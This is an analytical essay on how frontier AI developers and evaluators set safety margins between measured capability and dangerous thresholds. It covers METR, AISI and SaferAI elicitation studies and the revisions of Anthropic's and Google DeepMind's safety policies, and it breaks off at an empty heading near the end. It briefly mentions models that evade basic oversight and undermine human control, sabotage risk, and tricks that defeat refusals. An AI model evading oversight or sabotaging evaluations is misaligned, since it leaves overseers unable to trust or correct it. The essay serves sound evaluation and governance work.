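*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its main training run. Examples include teaching a model to use a web browser, putting solved examples in its prompt, and having it write many answers and submit the best one. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, and a ten-point gain on a maths test may not mean the same as a ten-point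 gain on a quiz, so the paper converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores p on its own and p* with the enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need computation C′ to score p*, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Models can gain from demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt. OpenAI trained several sizes of GPT-3, all on 300 billion tokens, so training computation was proportional to the number of parameters. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version with a few demonstrations beat the 175-billion-parameter version with none. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation by a factor of more than 175 / 6.7, or about 26. On two other tests, the equivalent factor was only about 2.

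OpenAI taught GPT-3 to browse the web by training it on recordings of people looking up answers. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at about 13, because using eight times as many recordings helped more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. This figure measures the value of more training in browsing, not the value of having a browser, so a tester who withheld web access could not use it to decide how much safety margin to add for the missing access.

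The browsing practice used only about 0.01% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. Across the techniques in the review, most gains were above 5, while the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original computation. Some techniques also increased the computation needed for each answer by a factor of 100 or more, but this matters little to someone who needs only a few answers. Gains can exceed the range of 5 to 20 that AISI cites, since several figures in the review are above 20 and many are lower bounds.

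One estimate in the review shows how to convert a multiplier into points for the clearance rule. On a set of maths problems, about 200 times more training computation raised the score from 52% to 72%. If every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, then

g = 20 × log(compute-equivalent gain) / log(200).

A fivefold gain adds about 6 points on this test, and a twentyfold gain adds about 11. A model 10 points below its threshold would therefore pass if evaluators allowed for a fivefold gain, but fail if they allowed for a twentyfold gain. The same gains could add far more or far fewer points on another test.

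### What the multipliers leave out

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on the papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had reason to choose tests on which their technique did well. The comparisons were also imperfect. On several tests of Google's PaLM models, asking a model to reason step by step appeared to help as much as multiplying training computation by 9 or more. But the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which made extra computation look less useful than it should have and the technique look more useful. The gains were much smaller in data from later models.

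A very high multiplier can also mean that more training does little for the task. If a model trained with ten times the computation scores almost the same, even a small improvement from a better prompt will look like a very large gain. For agents, the measure can be undefined. A language model without tools cannot break into a network however much training it has had, so no value of C′ exists. This is a serious gap for safety testing, because many of the capabilities that worry governments are found in agents.

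Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several techniques gives less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to say how much less. They recommended testing with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and adding a safety buffer. A developer might create this buffer by counting a task as passed at a lower success rate. Davidson and colleagues thought the buffer could be smaller if the developer monitors how customers use the model and can block a dangerous enhancement.

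### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR measured the gain directly in test points. It used 195 tasks that it believed were absent from the models' training data, including programming exercises, server repairs, research questions and estimation problems. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens. METR first ran successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold, then improved the scaffold for the last version.

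| Version of GPT-4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base model, before OpenAI's further training | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| Same release, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

The best scaffold gave the agent more tools, such as a browser and a file editor. At every step, the agent also generated eight possible actions, and METR used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick one.

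OpenAI's training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. A developer who tested only the base model would have needed a margin of 33 points to cover both steps, compared with 8 points for one who tested the June release. The developer could therefore have avoided most of the uncertainty by waiting to test the trained model. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise an agent's abilities dramatically once the model has been competently trained for agent tasks, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

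The last 8 points were not statistically significant. If the two error ranges were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 16 points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison might narrow the interval. Even so, a developer who wants a large enough safety margin should plan for a difference near the top of the interval rather than the 8 points at its middle.

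METR also had reasons to think its figures might be too high. It had chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and for some groups of tasks it had checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one. Tasks chosen this way tend to exaggerate the differences between agents, because few are too hard or too easy for all of them. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the model's 5% score was probably lower than it could have been.

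Other choices may have made the figures too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where easy improvements might remain because OpenAI had probably done less training. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which gave it less control than having the weights would. It also left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The reasons the figures may be too low matter more for a safety margin, because a thief with the weights could try everything that METR could not.

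The choice of scaffold could also lower a score. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. A tester who used one of them would have needed a larger safety margin without knowing it.

### From remaining failures to an adjusted score

METR published the experiment alongside elicitation guidelines for deciding how much later gain to allow for. The guidelines are meant to estimate what moderate further effort could achieve without making testers do all of that work first. Testers start with a model that has basic training and good tools, and a set of practice tasks. They study why the model fails and keep making improvements until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or have dealt with the five largest and new types are appearing. Then they run the final test.

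METR's guidelines treat a remaining failure according to how easily someone could fix it. Besides the spurious and real failures that matter for missing knowledge, they have a category for tradeoffs, where a fix helps on one task but causes trouble on others. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes elsewhere. Testers can correct such failures in the final test, or try to fix them during practice and accept any that remain.

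When testers correct failures in the final test, part of the later gain counts toward M instead of g. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, and 12 of its failures come from a badly formatted command. METR lets testers count those 12 as successes, which raises M to 52, so the margin no longer has to cover that repair. If the developer then adds a gain taken from an experiment that included similar repairs, it counts the repairs twice. Counting the failed tasks as successes can also overstate M, since the agent might have failed at a later step. Testers can avoid this by fixing the fault and letting the run continue, which METR also allows.

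Under METR's example protocol for testing autonomous agents, the developer adjusts a model's score before taking an action, to allow for what could happen to the model as a result. The adjustment covers the extra computation if the developer plans to train a larger version, and fine-tuning by anyone who downloads the weights if it plans to publish them. METR gave no general formula, but it offered the GPT-4 experiment as a rough guide and suggested similar experiments to find how scores rise with effort or training.

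Evaluators then state that they believe the margin is sufficient. METR recommends later measuring the model's actual performance and comparing it with the projection. A developer could use that comparison to check whether its past margins were large enough.

METR considered a month of failed attempts by a developer's team to be moderately good evidence that nobody else would find huge gains without a large effort. It added that the team might have missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents could later make the same improvement easy. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines.

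### The one-hour bound

The example protocol expresses capability as a time horizon. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long a human needs, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. Level 0 covers 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and level 6 reaches about 256 hours. Testers add up the model's success rates at all the levels to get L, and the horizon in hours is

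H = 4^L / 60.

A model that completes every task in the first three levels and nothing harder has L = 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes. If better elicitation raised its success rate by 10 percentage points at each of five levels, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double. A small gain in success rate can therefore be a large gain in horizon, so a developer has to set the margin in the same units as the threshold.

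METR offered one very conservative bound, which allowed for some later growth. If a model's horizon was under an hour, METR thought it unlikely that releasing the model, or training a successor with up to four times the computation, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The bound applied only to autonomous systems, and METR warned that a model could fall below it and still give dangerous scientific advice.

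Frontier models passed this bound long ago. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier bound, because METR now estimates horizons by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and the 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is far above that limit.

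The problem persisted in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test gives only a minimum for M, which cannot show that the model is below a threshold, whatever the value of g. For example, a test with almost no tasks above 16 hours cannot show that a model falls short of a 40-hour horizon.

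### Token budgets after 2024

In METR's GPT-4 experiment, extra tokens had stopped helping by the 500,000-token limit, which METR had set at ten or more times what an efficient solution should need. METR's example protocol required a budget of at least twice the cost of human labour for each task. METR explained that agents generally made little use of much larger budgets.

That is no longer true of the best models on cyber tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular ran a similar study with up to 1,000 turns. Some of AISI's tasks again needed more than 10 million tokens.

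AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at a little over 5 points each. If the pattern continued, 100 million tokens would give about 35%. For comparison, METR's better tools and action selection added 8 points in 2024.

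If the threshold were 25%, this model would score 20 points below it on the small budget and 5 points above it on the large one. An attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford this on the day of release, so the gain belongs in M. The margin should cover only gains beyond the largest budget tested.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI has used up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects that performance would probably still improve beyond that. When performance is still rising at the largest token budget tested, testers have no natural place to stop. They can extrapolate to estimate what an attacker with ten times the budget would achieve, but the estimate becomes less reliable the further they extrapolate.

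The different results from METR and AISI probably have several causes. Most of METR's tasks were short enough that an agent either solved them quickly or got stuck, while an agent has many chances to recover during a long cyberattack. AISI also used software that condensed earlier steps so that the agent could keep going. But when AISI compared old and new models in the same type of scaffold, the newer ones made better use of extra tokens, so improvements in the models account for some of the change. AISI warns that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, noting that METR's results suggest it does not hold for all software tasks.

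Some published figures come from tests that used less than the largest budget. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their cyber time horizons, because it wants to compare models over time and the newest ones succeed too often without a limit. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A horizon measured this way is useful for following a trend, but a developer who used it in the clearance rule would need a much larger margin.

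Irregular has proposed choosing a token budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for small budgets because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls to a lowest point as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that are already hopeless. The budget at the lowest point suits an attacker who wants the most break-ins for the money. A government pursuing one valuable target would pay more per success, so a test that stops at the lowest point still needs a margin for such attackers.

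A token curve also cannot be used to predict the effect of further training. After first reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer snapshot of the same model. The new snapshot completed Cooling Tower, a cyber range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone relying on the earlier results would have needed a margin for that improvement.

### AISI's standard for elicitation experiments

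Estimates from such different experiments are hard to combine. Even within METR's data, the gain is 33 points or 8, depending on whether the comparison starts from the base model or the trained one. AISI wrote its elicitation protocol, a checklist for its research teams, partly because inconsistent methods made it difficult to apply lessons from one experiment to another.

Researchers first choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a small pilot. They check that information from the test has not leaked into the material they use to improve the model. They then look for obvious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. They can also set up groups of agents that criticise one another's work. AISI treats some of this as a practical skill whose rules are still being developed.

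Teams report their results in a common format and include techniques that did not work. This avoids the publication bias in the data that Davidson and colleagues had to use. If ten teams try a technique and only the two with large improvements publish, the average published gain will be far too high. A developer also needs negative results to argue that reasonable attempts to improve a model have run out.

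AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power, so the same model can need more than one value of g. A novice may gain little from a group of cooperating agents that takes an expert to set up, while a well-funded team could use it at once. The novice's g would rise quickly if someone packaged the agents as a simple program, so a developer should not assume that the gap will last.

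The institute thinks elicitation may also help with forecasting. If a technique improves a model as much as five times more training would, then today's model with the technique gives an inexpensive preview of what a model trained with five times the computation might do without it. The preview is rough because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, extra training tends to improve many abilities together, while an enhancement often improves only a few.

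### SaferAI's forecast

A safety margin for a model with public or stolen weights has to last for years, because the developer can't withdraw the model when tools improve. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, part of risk research at SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how much a fixed model like this improves each year as people invent better techniques to use with it.

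Most published trends don't measure how much a model improves after it is tested. For example, the length of software tasks that frontier models can complete has doubled about every four months since late 2024, according to AISI's reading of METR's data. That trend compares new models with old ones, so it reflects both better training and better tools. Using it as g would overstate the improvement in a model whose weights stay the same.

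Lifland and colleagues started with the gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected, added more techniques and reduced many of the figures to represent an average task. They then guessed how well the techniques combine. Demonstrations had a gain of 26 and step-by-step reasoning a gain of about 3. Full combination would give 78, but they expected the two to overlap and raised the second gain to the power of 0.5:

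26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45.

They combined the totals for five categories of technique in a similar way, giving the largest its full value and each smaller one progressively less weight. The final totals in their table were 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among several answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. With their preferred weights, the formula gives

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000.

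Multiplying the five totals without any discount would give more than 800 million. Any overall estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how the techniques combine, which is the part with the least evidence.

Lifland and colleagues estimated from the growth of the combined figure that enhancements are worth about ten times more training computation each year. Other defensible weights gave estimates from 4 to 40 times. That is about 9 points a year, with a range from 5 to 14, on the maths test used for the conversion above. A developer with a 10-point margin could not tell from this forecast whether the margin would last nine months or two years.

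The three researchers asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They published the work as a draft to get comments, and it contains at least one apparent error. The running total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique that, by their own rule, should have added nothing. Without the jump, the combined figure would be about 19,000 instead of 45,000. They also noted that later techniques often use more computing power, which makes progress look faster than it would if computing power were fixed. Gains on any one model are also limited. In their example, no enhancement could plausibly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

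The forecast is also dated, because its newest techniques are from October 2023. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into many models before testing them, so M already includes those gains. The forecast's list of techniques doesn't include budgets of tens of millions of tokens. Nobody can tell from the old data whether the next year's techniques will add more or less than the earlier ones did.

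Lifland and colleagues wanted experiments that keep one model fixed, try techniques separately and together, and measure dangerous abilities directly instead of converting everything into computation. METR's 2024 experiment came close to this. The scaffolds roughly followed a year of METR's own development work, and the same release of GPT-4 gained 8 points over that year. Any developer could repeat this by testing last year's model with this year's tools. That would measure g for the older model, and probably give a minimum for the new one if newer models keep gaining more from the same aids.

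## Compute-based margins at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety margins into their policies when few researchers had measured how much a fixed model improves after testing. Both companies defined their margins in terms of training compute, which a developer can plan and count, but they have since dropped the specific figures.

In September 2023, Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories (Anthropic, 2023). It placed Claude 2, its newest model, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.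 Anthropic promised to pause training before a model outgrew the security measures in place.

### Tests at every fourfold increase

Models become more capable while they train, and thorough tests are slow, so a company may not notice a danger in time to pause. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through a training run.

Anthropic also designed the tests to trigger early. It aimed for a 6x buffer, meaning that a model should set off the warning when reaching the dangerous level would still take six times its effective compute. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue while staff ran them.

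Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. The warning should then come at D/6. Suppose a model falls just short of that point, and training continues until the next test is due, at four times the compute. The model has now reached

4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67 D,

and the room left is 6/4, or 1.5x. That remainder also has to last until the new tests are finished.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed improved a model as much as increasing its training compute more than fivefold would. The table shows what would happen if Anthropic's tests had missed one technique equivalent to an increase of exactly 5x.

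| Growth since the last test | Room left | Effective level once someone uses the missed technique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6x | 0.8 D |
| 2x | 3x | 1.7 D |
| 3x | 2x | 2.5 D |
| 4x | 1.5x | 3.3 D |

The full buffer would cover the technique on the day of the test, but not after the model had grown by more than 1.2x. This is the worst case, because the model only just avoided the warning. A model that tested at D/24 would still have the full 6x buffer after growing fourfold.

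A factor of six is also hard to detect with an ordinary test. On the maths test in Davidson and colleagues' review, a factor of six corresponds to about 7 points and a factor of 1.5 to about 1.5 points. If that test had 100 questions and the model scored about 60%, two standard errors would be almost 10 points, so the measurement error would be larger than the whole buffer.

### What the 6x buffer was meant to cover

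Judging the whole policy by the 1.5x figure would be unfair. Anthropic designed the buffer for growth between tests. It addressed better tools and fine-tuning separately, by promising to repeat the tests every three months whether or not a model had grown.

The definition of ASL-3 also covered techniques that already existed. A model counted as ASL-3 if the best elicitation methods Anthropic knew of could make it do something dangerous with extra work costing less than 1% of the model's training cost. OpenAI's browsing training for GPT-3 would have fallen well within that limit. Under the policy, the measured score had to include the gain from a known technique worth 5x in training compute, and the margin had to cover only techniques invented later.

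Three months of new elicitation techniques could still use up much of the 6x margin. SaferAI's central forecast is a tenfold gain per year, which is 10^(1/4), or about 1.8x, over three months. If a model also grew almost fourfold in that time, the total would be about 7x, slightly more than the margin. At the low end of the forecast, 4x a year, the total would be 5.7x, just within the margin, and at the high end, 40x a year, it would be 10x. These figures assume that the gains multiply fully and that the model only just avoided the warning, and the forecast itself is weak evidence. They suggest that 6x was a sensible margin if elicitation improves slowly but too small if it improves quickly.

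Repeat tests also offer no protection if the weights are stolen. Anthropic recognised that post-training progress might require more caution at higher safety levels, such as testing at every doubling of effective compute or keeping a larger buffer.

Anthropic also relied on the buffer to cover its mistakes. If it discovered that it had under-elicited a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model. But a model released near the end of an interval would have had a buffer of only 1.5x left to cover such a mistake.

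### From a compute ratio to a pass mark

To use the buffer, Anthropic had to turn a ratio of training computation into a pass mark. For autonomous abilities, it listed five placeholder tasks that should each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to add a feature to Flask, a widely used package for building websites, and another was to fine-tune an open-source language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday.

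In these open-book tests, the model had a command line connected to the internet and, where a task needed it, a prepaid cloud-computing account. The safety margin therefore did not have to account for missing web access on these tasks. Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 of computation per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's time, and planned to raise that budget to account for known improvements it had not yet built.

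A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought someone could easily improve a model that succeeded a tenth of the time. Passing at least half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic set this threshold low to provide the safety buffer.

A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of passing a task in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10). If it had that success rate on all five tasks and the tries were independent, it would pass at least three about 77% of the time. So almost a quarter of the time, the test would miss the kind of model that Anthropic thought someone could easily improve.

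Anthropic had also not shown that the pass mark corresponded to a 6x buffer. To do so, it would have needed to know how success on these tasks rises with effective compute. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

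The same review found that Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step or submit the best of several answers. Anthropic considered substantial under-elicitation unlikely. But in SaferAI's forecast, step-by-step reasoning alone was equivalent to about a 3x increase in compute, twice the margin left at the end of an interval, so such an omission could have mattered for a model close to the warning level.

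### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the buffer with a requirement to show that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold. Anthropic explained in the changelog, reprinted in the latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic kept a numerical buffer as an aspiration.

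Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but revised it. It would run a full assessment when a model's results on automated tests in dangerous subjects had improved as much as they would with four times more effective compute. These tests suited the purpose better than a general measure such as how well a model predicts text, because a model can improve much faster at hacking than at language as a whole. Anthropic would also reassess after six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. It based this second trigger on time because it had no good way to measure that progress.

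The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic said had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. At SaferAI's central rate, six months of new techniques are worth about 3.2x, compared with 1.8x for three months. The longer interval was therefore worthwhile if the extra time let testers find improvements worth at least another 1.8x. That is plausible because rushed tests had left out step-by-step reasoning, but Anthropic published no measurement of the benefit.

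Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept these rules. Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model even with the resources of a realistic attacker. It had to assume that people might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, so it tested models without refusal training. The policy listed scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting as examples of the attacker's resources. It did not list web access, although almost any realistic attacker has it.

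To account for gains after the test, Anthropic required that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements. It counted a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a large amount of custom infrastructure. Anthropic said it included headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through a fine-tuning service in the following months, but it called such effects very difficult to estimate.

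This standard covers steady, predictable progress and excludes surprising advances, but it doesn't define the boundary between them. A developer that expects new techniques to add 3x in six months should include all of that in the margin. If a new kind of scaffold adds 20x instead, the developer could call the gain surprising and still have followed the policy, even though the model is now dangerous.

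Anthropic also required informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve and how the model would score when the next tests began. It hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risk. At the next round, Anthropic could have compared each forecast with the new score and adjusted its headroom accordingly.

Two other rules gave extra protection near a threshold. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could allow less than the usual fourfold growth until stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic also used an earlier checkpoint to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research. If a model could not handle a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks, Anthropic assumed that it could not automate a junior researcher's job. The gap between the two abilities served as a margin, but nobody had measured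 it in compute.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

The most important protection in version 2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic would then apply the stronger safeguards and check whether the model also needed the next level.

Anthropic first used this rule in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The trial of written weapons plans had not settled whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without concluding that it had. A footnote in the policy had already described a possibly long period in which a model is not demonstrably close to a threshold, but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

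The clearance rule works the same way if the developer has to prove that M + g + e is below T. A developer that knows little about later gains or measurement error cannot prove this, so the model fails. The margin widens with the developer's uncertainty, without anyone having to choose a number such as 6x in advance. The rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because those with weak evidence have to pay for safeguards that better evidence might show to be unnecessary.

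Anthropic still decides what evidence is sufficient. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. A developer under commercial pressure could accept weaker evidence without changing its policy.

The safeguards can change too. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, the month Anthropic released Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic argued that weapons help would more probably reach large numbers of people through a trick that defeats a model's refusals than through theft of the weights. That may be right, but "acting as though the threshold has been crossed" required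 somewhat less after the change.

A burden of proof also works best when the next set of safeguards is ready. For Opus 4, Anthropic had ASL-3 measures ready to use. It had not yet specified the measures for ASL-4, so if it had been unable to rule out that a model had reached the next weapons threshold, it would have faced much harder choices, such as withdrawing the model or pausing training.

By early 2026 the difficulty had spread to AI research. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate a junior researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so it did not have to decide a close case before doing the safety work.

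### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect two weeks later, on 24 February. It separated what Anthropic planned to do by itself from what the company thought the whole industry should do, and it stopped defining future safety levels as fixed lists of controls. For each capability threshold, it recommended that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is low. It also removed the fourfold trigger without setting a new number.

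Anthropic's main reason was a collective-action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

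That argument concerns what to do when a model fails a test, and it gives no reason to measure the distance to a threshold less precisely. Anthropic had given up the 6x buffer 16 months earlier because it had no way to measure that margin. A company could report that a model has only 1.5x of room left before the threshold, so that readers know how much risk it is accepting, and still argue that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

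Anthropic acknowledged that developers who rely on arguments may disagree about what makes a good one. It thought the best solution was for third parties to judge the arguments, probably under government regulation. Until then, the company making an argument also decides whether it is strong enough. A further objection is that Anthropic's firmest promises to delay now depend on its competitors. They apply if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its rivals can show that they have contained the risk. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless rivals, when the temptation to accept a thin margin is greatest.

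Readers also found the new wording unclear, because a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress could refer either to progress itself or to researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress itself, and stated more clearly that it could still pause whenever it thought this was appropriate.

Regular reporting has replaced the compute trigger. Under version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic finds that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

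How much a model can change between reports depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, effective compute that would normally grow ninefold in a year grows 81-fold.

| Time between reports | Growth at the normal rate | Growth at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7x | 3x |
| 6 months | 3x | 9x |

At the normal rate in this example, growth over even a six-month gap is less than the old fourfold interval. At the doubled rate, it would exceed the entire 6x buffer. The extra analyses are meant to catch such a jump, but staff must first recognise that a model is "significantly" more capable, whereas the old trigger was a numerical threshold. The schedule is therefore weakest when AI speeds up its own development, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most.

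The size of the margin matters less where safeguards already exist. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known chemical and biological weapons, so misjudging how close a model is to that threshold should do little damage. Anthropic is much less confident about models that could automate AI research. For these models, it recommends security that would withstand even the best-resourced attackers not covered by a credible safety regime, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI without help from others.

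Outside review could make the arguments more reliable. Anthropic requires it only when a report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. A reviewer could, for example, ask the company to state its estimate of later gains. That would restore some of what the policy lost when Anthropic removed the number.

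### Google DeepMind's intervals and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took a similar approach. It uses critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added protections. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" that would leave an adequate safety buffer between rounds.

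*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes that buffer as at least 6x. If it was exactly 6x, a model that just avoided the warning would have a margin of 6/6, or 1x, when the next test was due. The model could reach the dangerous level at that moment, leaving no margin for a missed technique or for the time needed to run the test. Anthropic's margin of 1.5x was small but still greater than 1x.

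Later versions dropped the compute interval.

| Version | When Google DeepMind tests | How it leaves a margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim | Early-warning tests with an "adequate" buffer |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and when a model may be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones | Alert thresholds |
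| 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion | Alert thresholds that the company may adjust |

Google DeepMind introduced an alert threshold in version 2.0 to flag when a model might soon reach a critical level. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) added more detail about its wider risk assessments, including how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

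Testing before release has a practical advantage over testing at a fixed compute interval, because the result arrives when the company must decide. But it does less to catch dangerous abilities during a long training run, when someone inside the company could already use or steal the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly addresses this by providing for assessments throughout development "as appropriate". It also exempts releases to a small group of trusted testers from a full assessment if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

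The early-warning tests measure how close a model is to a critical level. The company combines the scores with expert opinion and other information to judge whether the model has reached the alert threshold, which it sets "marginally" below the critical level. The gap should be large enough that a model cannot cross it before the next full assessment.

Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60 on a hacking test and the alert threshold is 50. (These numbers are invented.) If models usually gain 8 points between tests, a model that scores 49 today should score about 57 next time, and the 10-point gap is enough. If progress speeds up to 16 points between tests, the same model would reach 65 without having set off an alert beforehand. The company could lower the alert threshold to 44, or test twice as often so that models again gain 8 points between tests.

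Google DeepMind says only that it "may" adopt either response if progress makes the buffer inadequate. It has not said what rate of progress would require a change, or published the size of the gap in points or compute. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the gap was large enough for a given model, or whether the company should already have changed it.

The alert threshold can also move up. When a model reaches it, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan. Most plans involve stronger protections. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead reset the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original test was too easy, since a warning that goes off for every model is useless. But a company that raises the threshold after each alert could let a series of models approach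 the critical level without strengthening its safeguards. Publishing the old and new thresholds together, with the evidence for the change, would let others distinguish the two cases.

An alert at Google DeepMind leads to further analysis, and the company may still decide that the model is below the critical level. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, by contrast, unclear evidence automatically led to the stronger safeguards.

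Google DeepMind does use a burden of proof for one risk. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels, which trigger proportionate protections at a lower level of ability. One applies when a model is so aware of its situation and so good at evading basic oversight that the company "cannot rule out" that it could seriously undermine human control. The company's uncertainty is therefore part of the threshold. The corresponding level for weapons instead requires a material risk of significant harm.

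### What Google DeepMind's tests must supply

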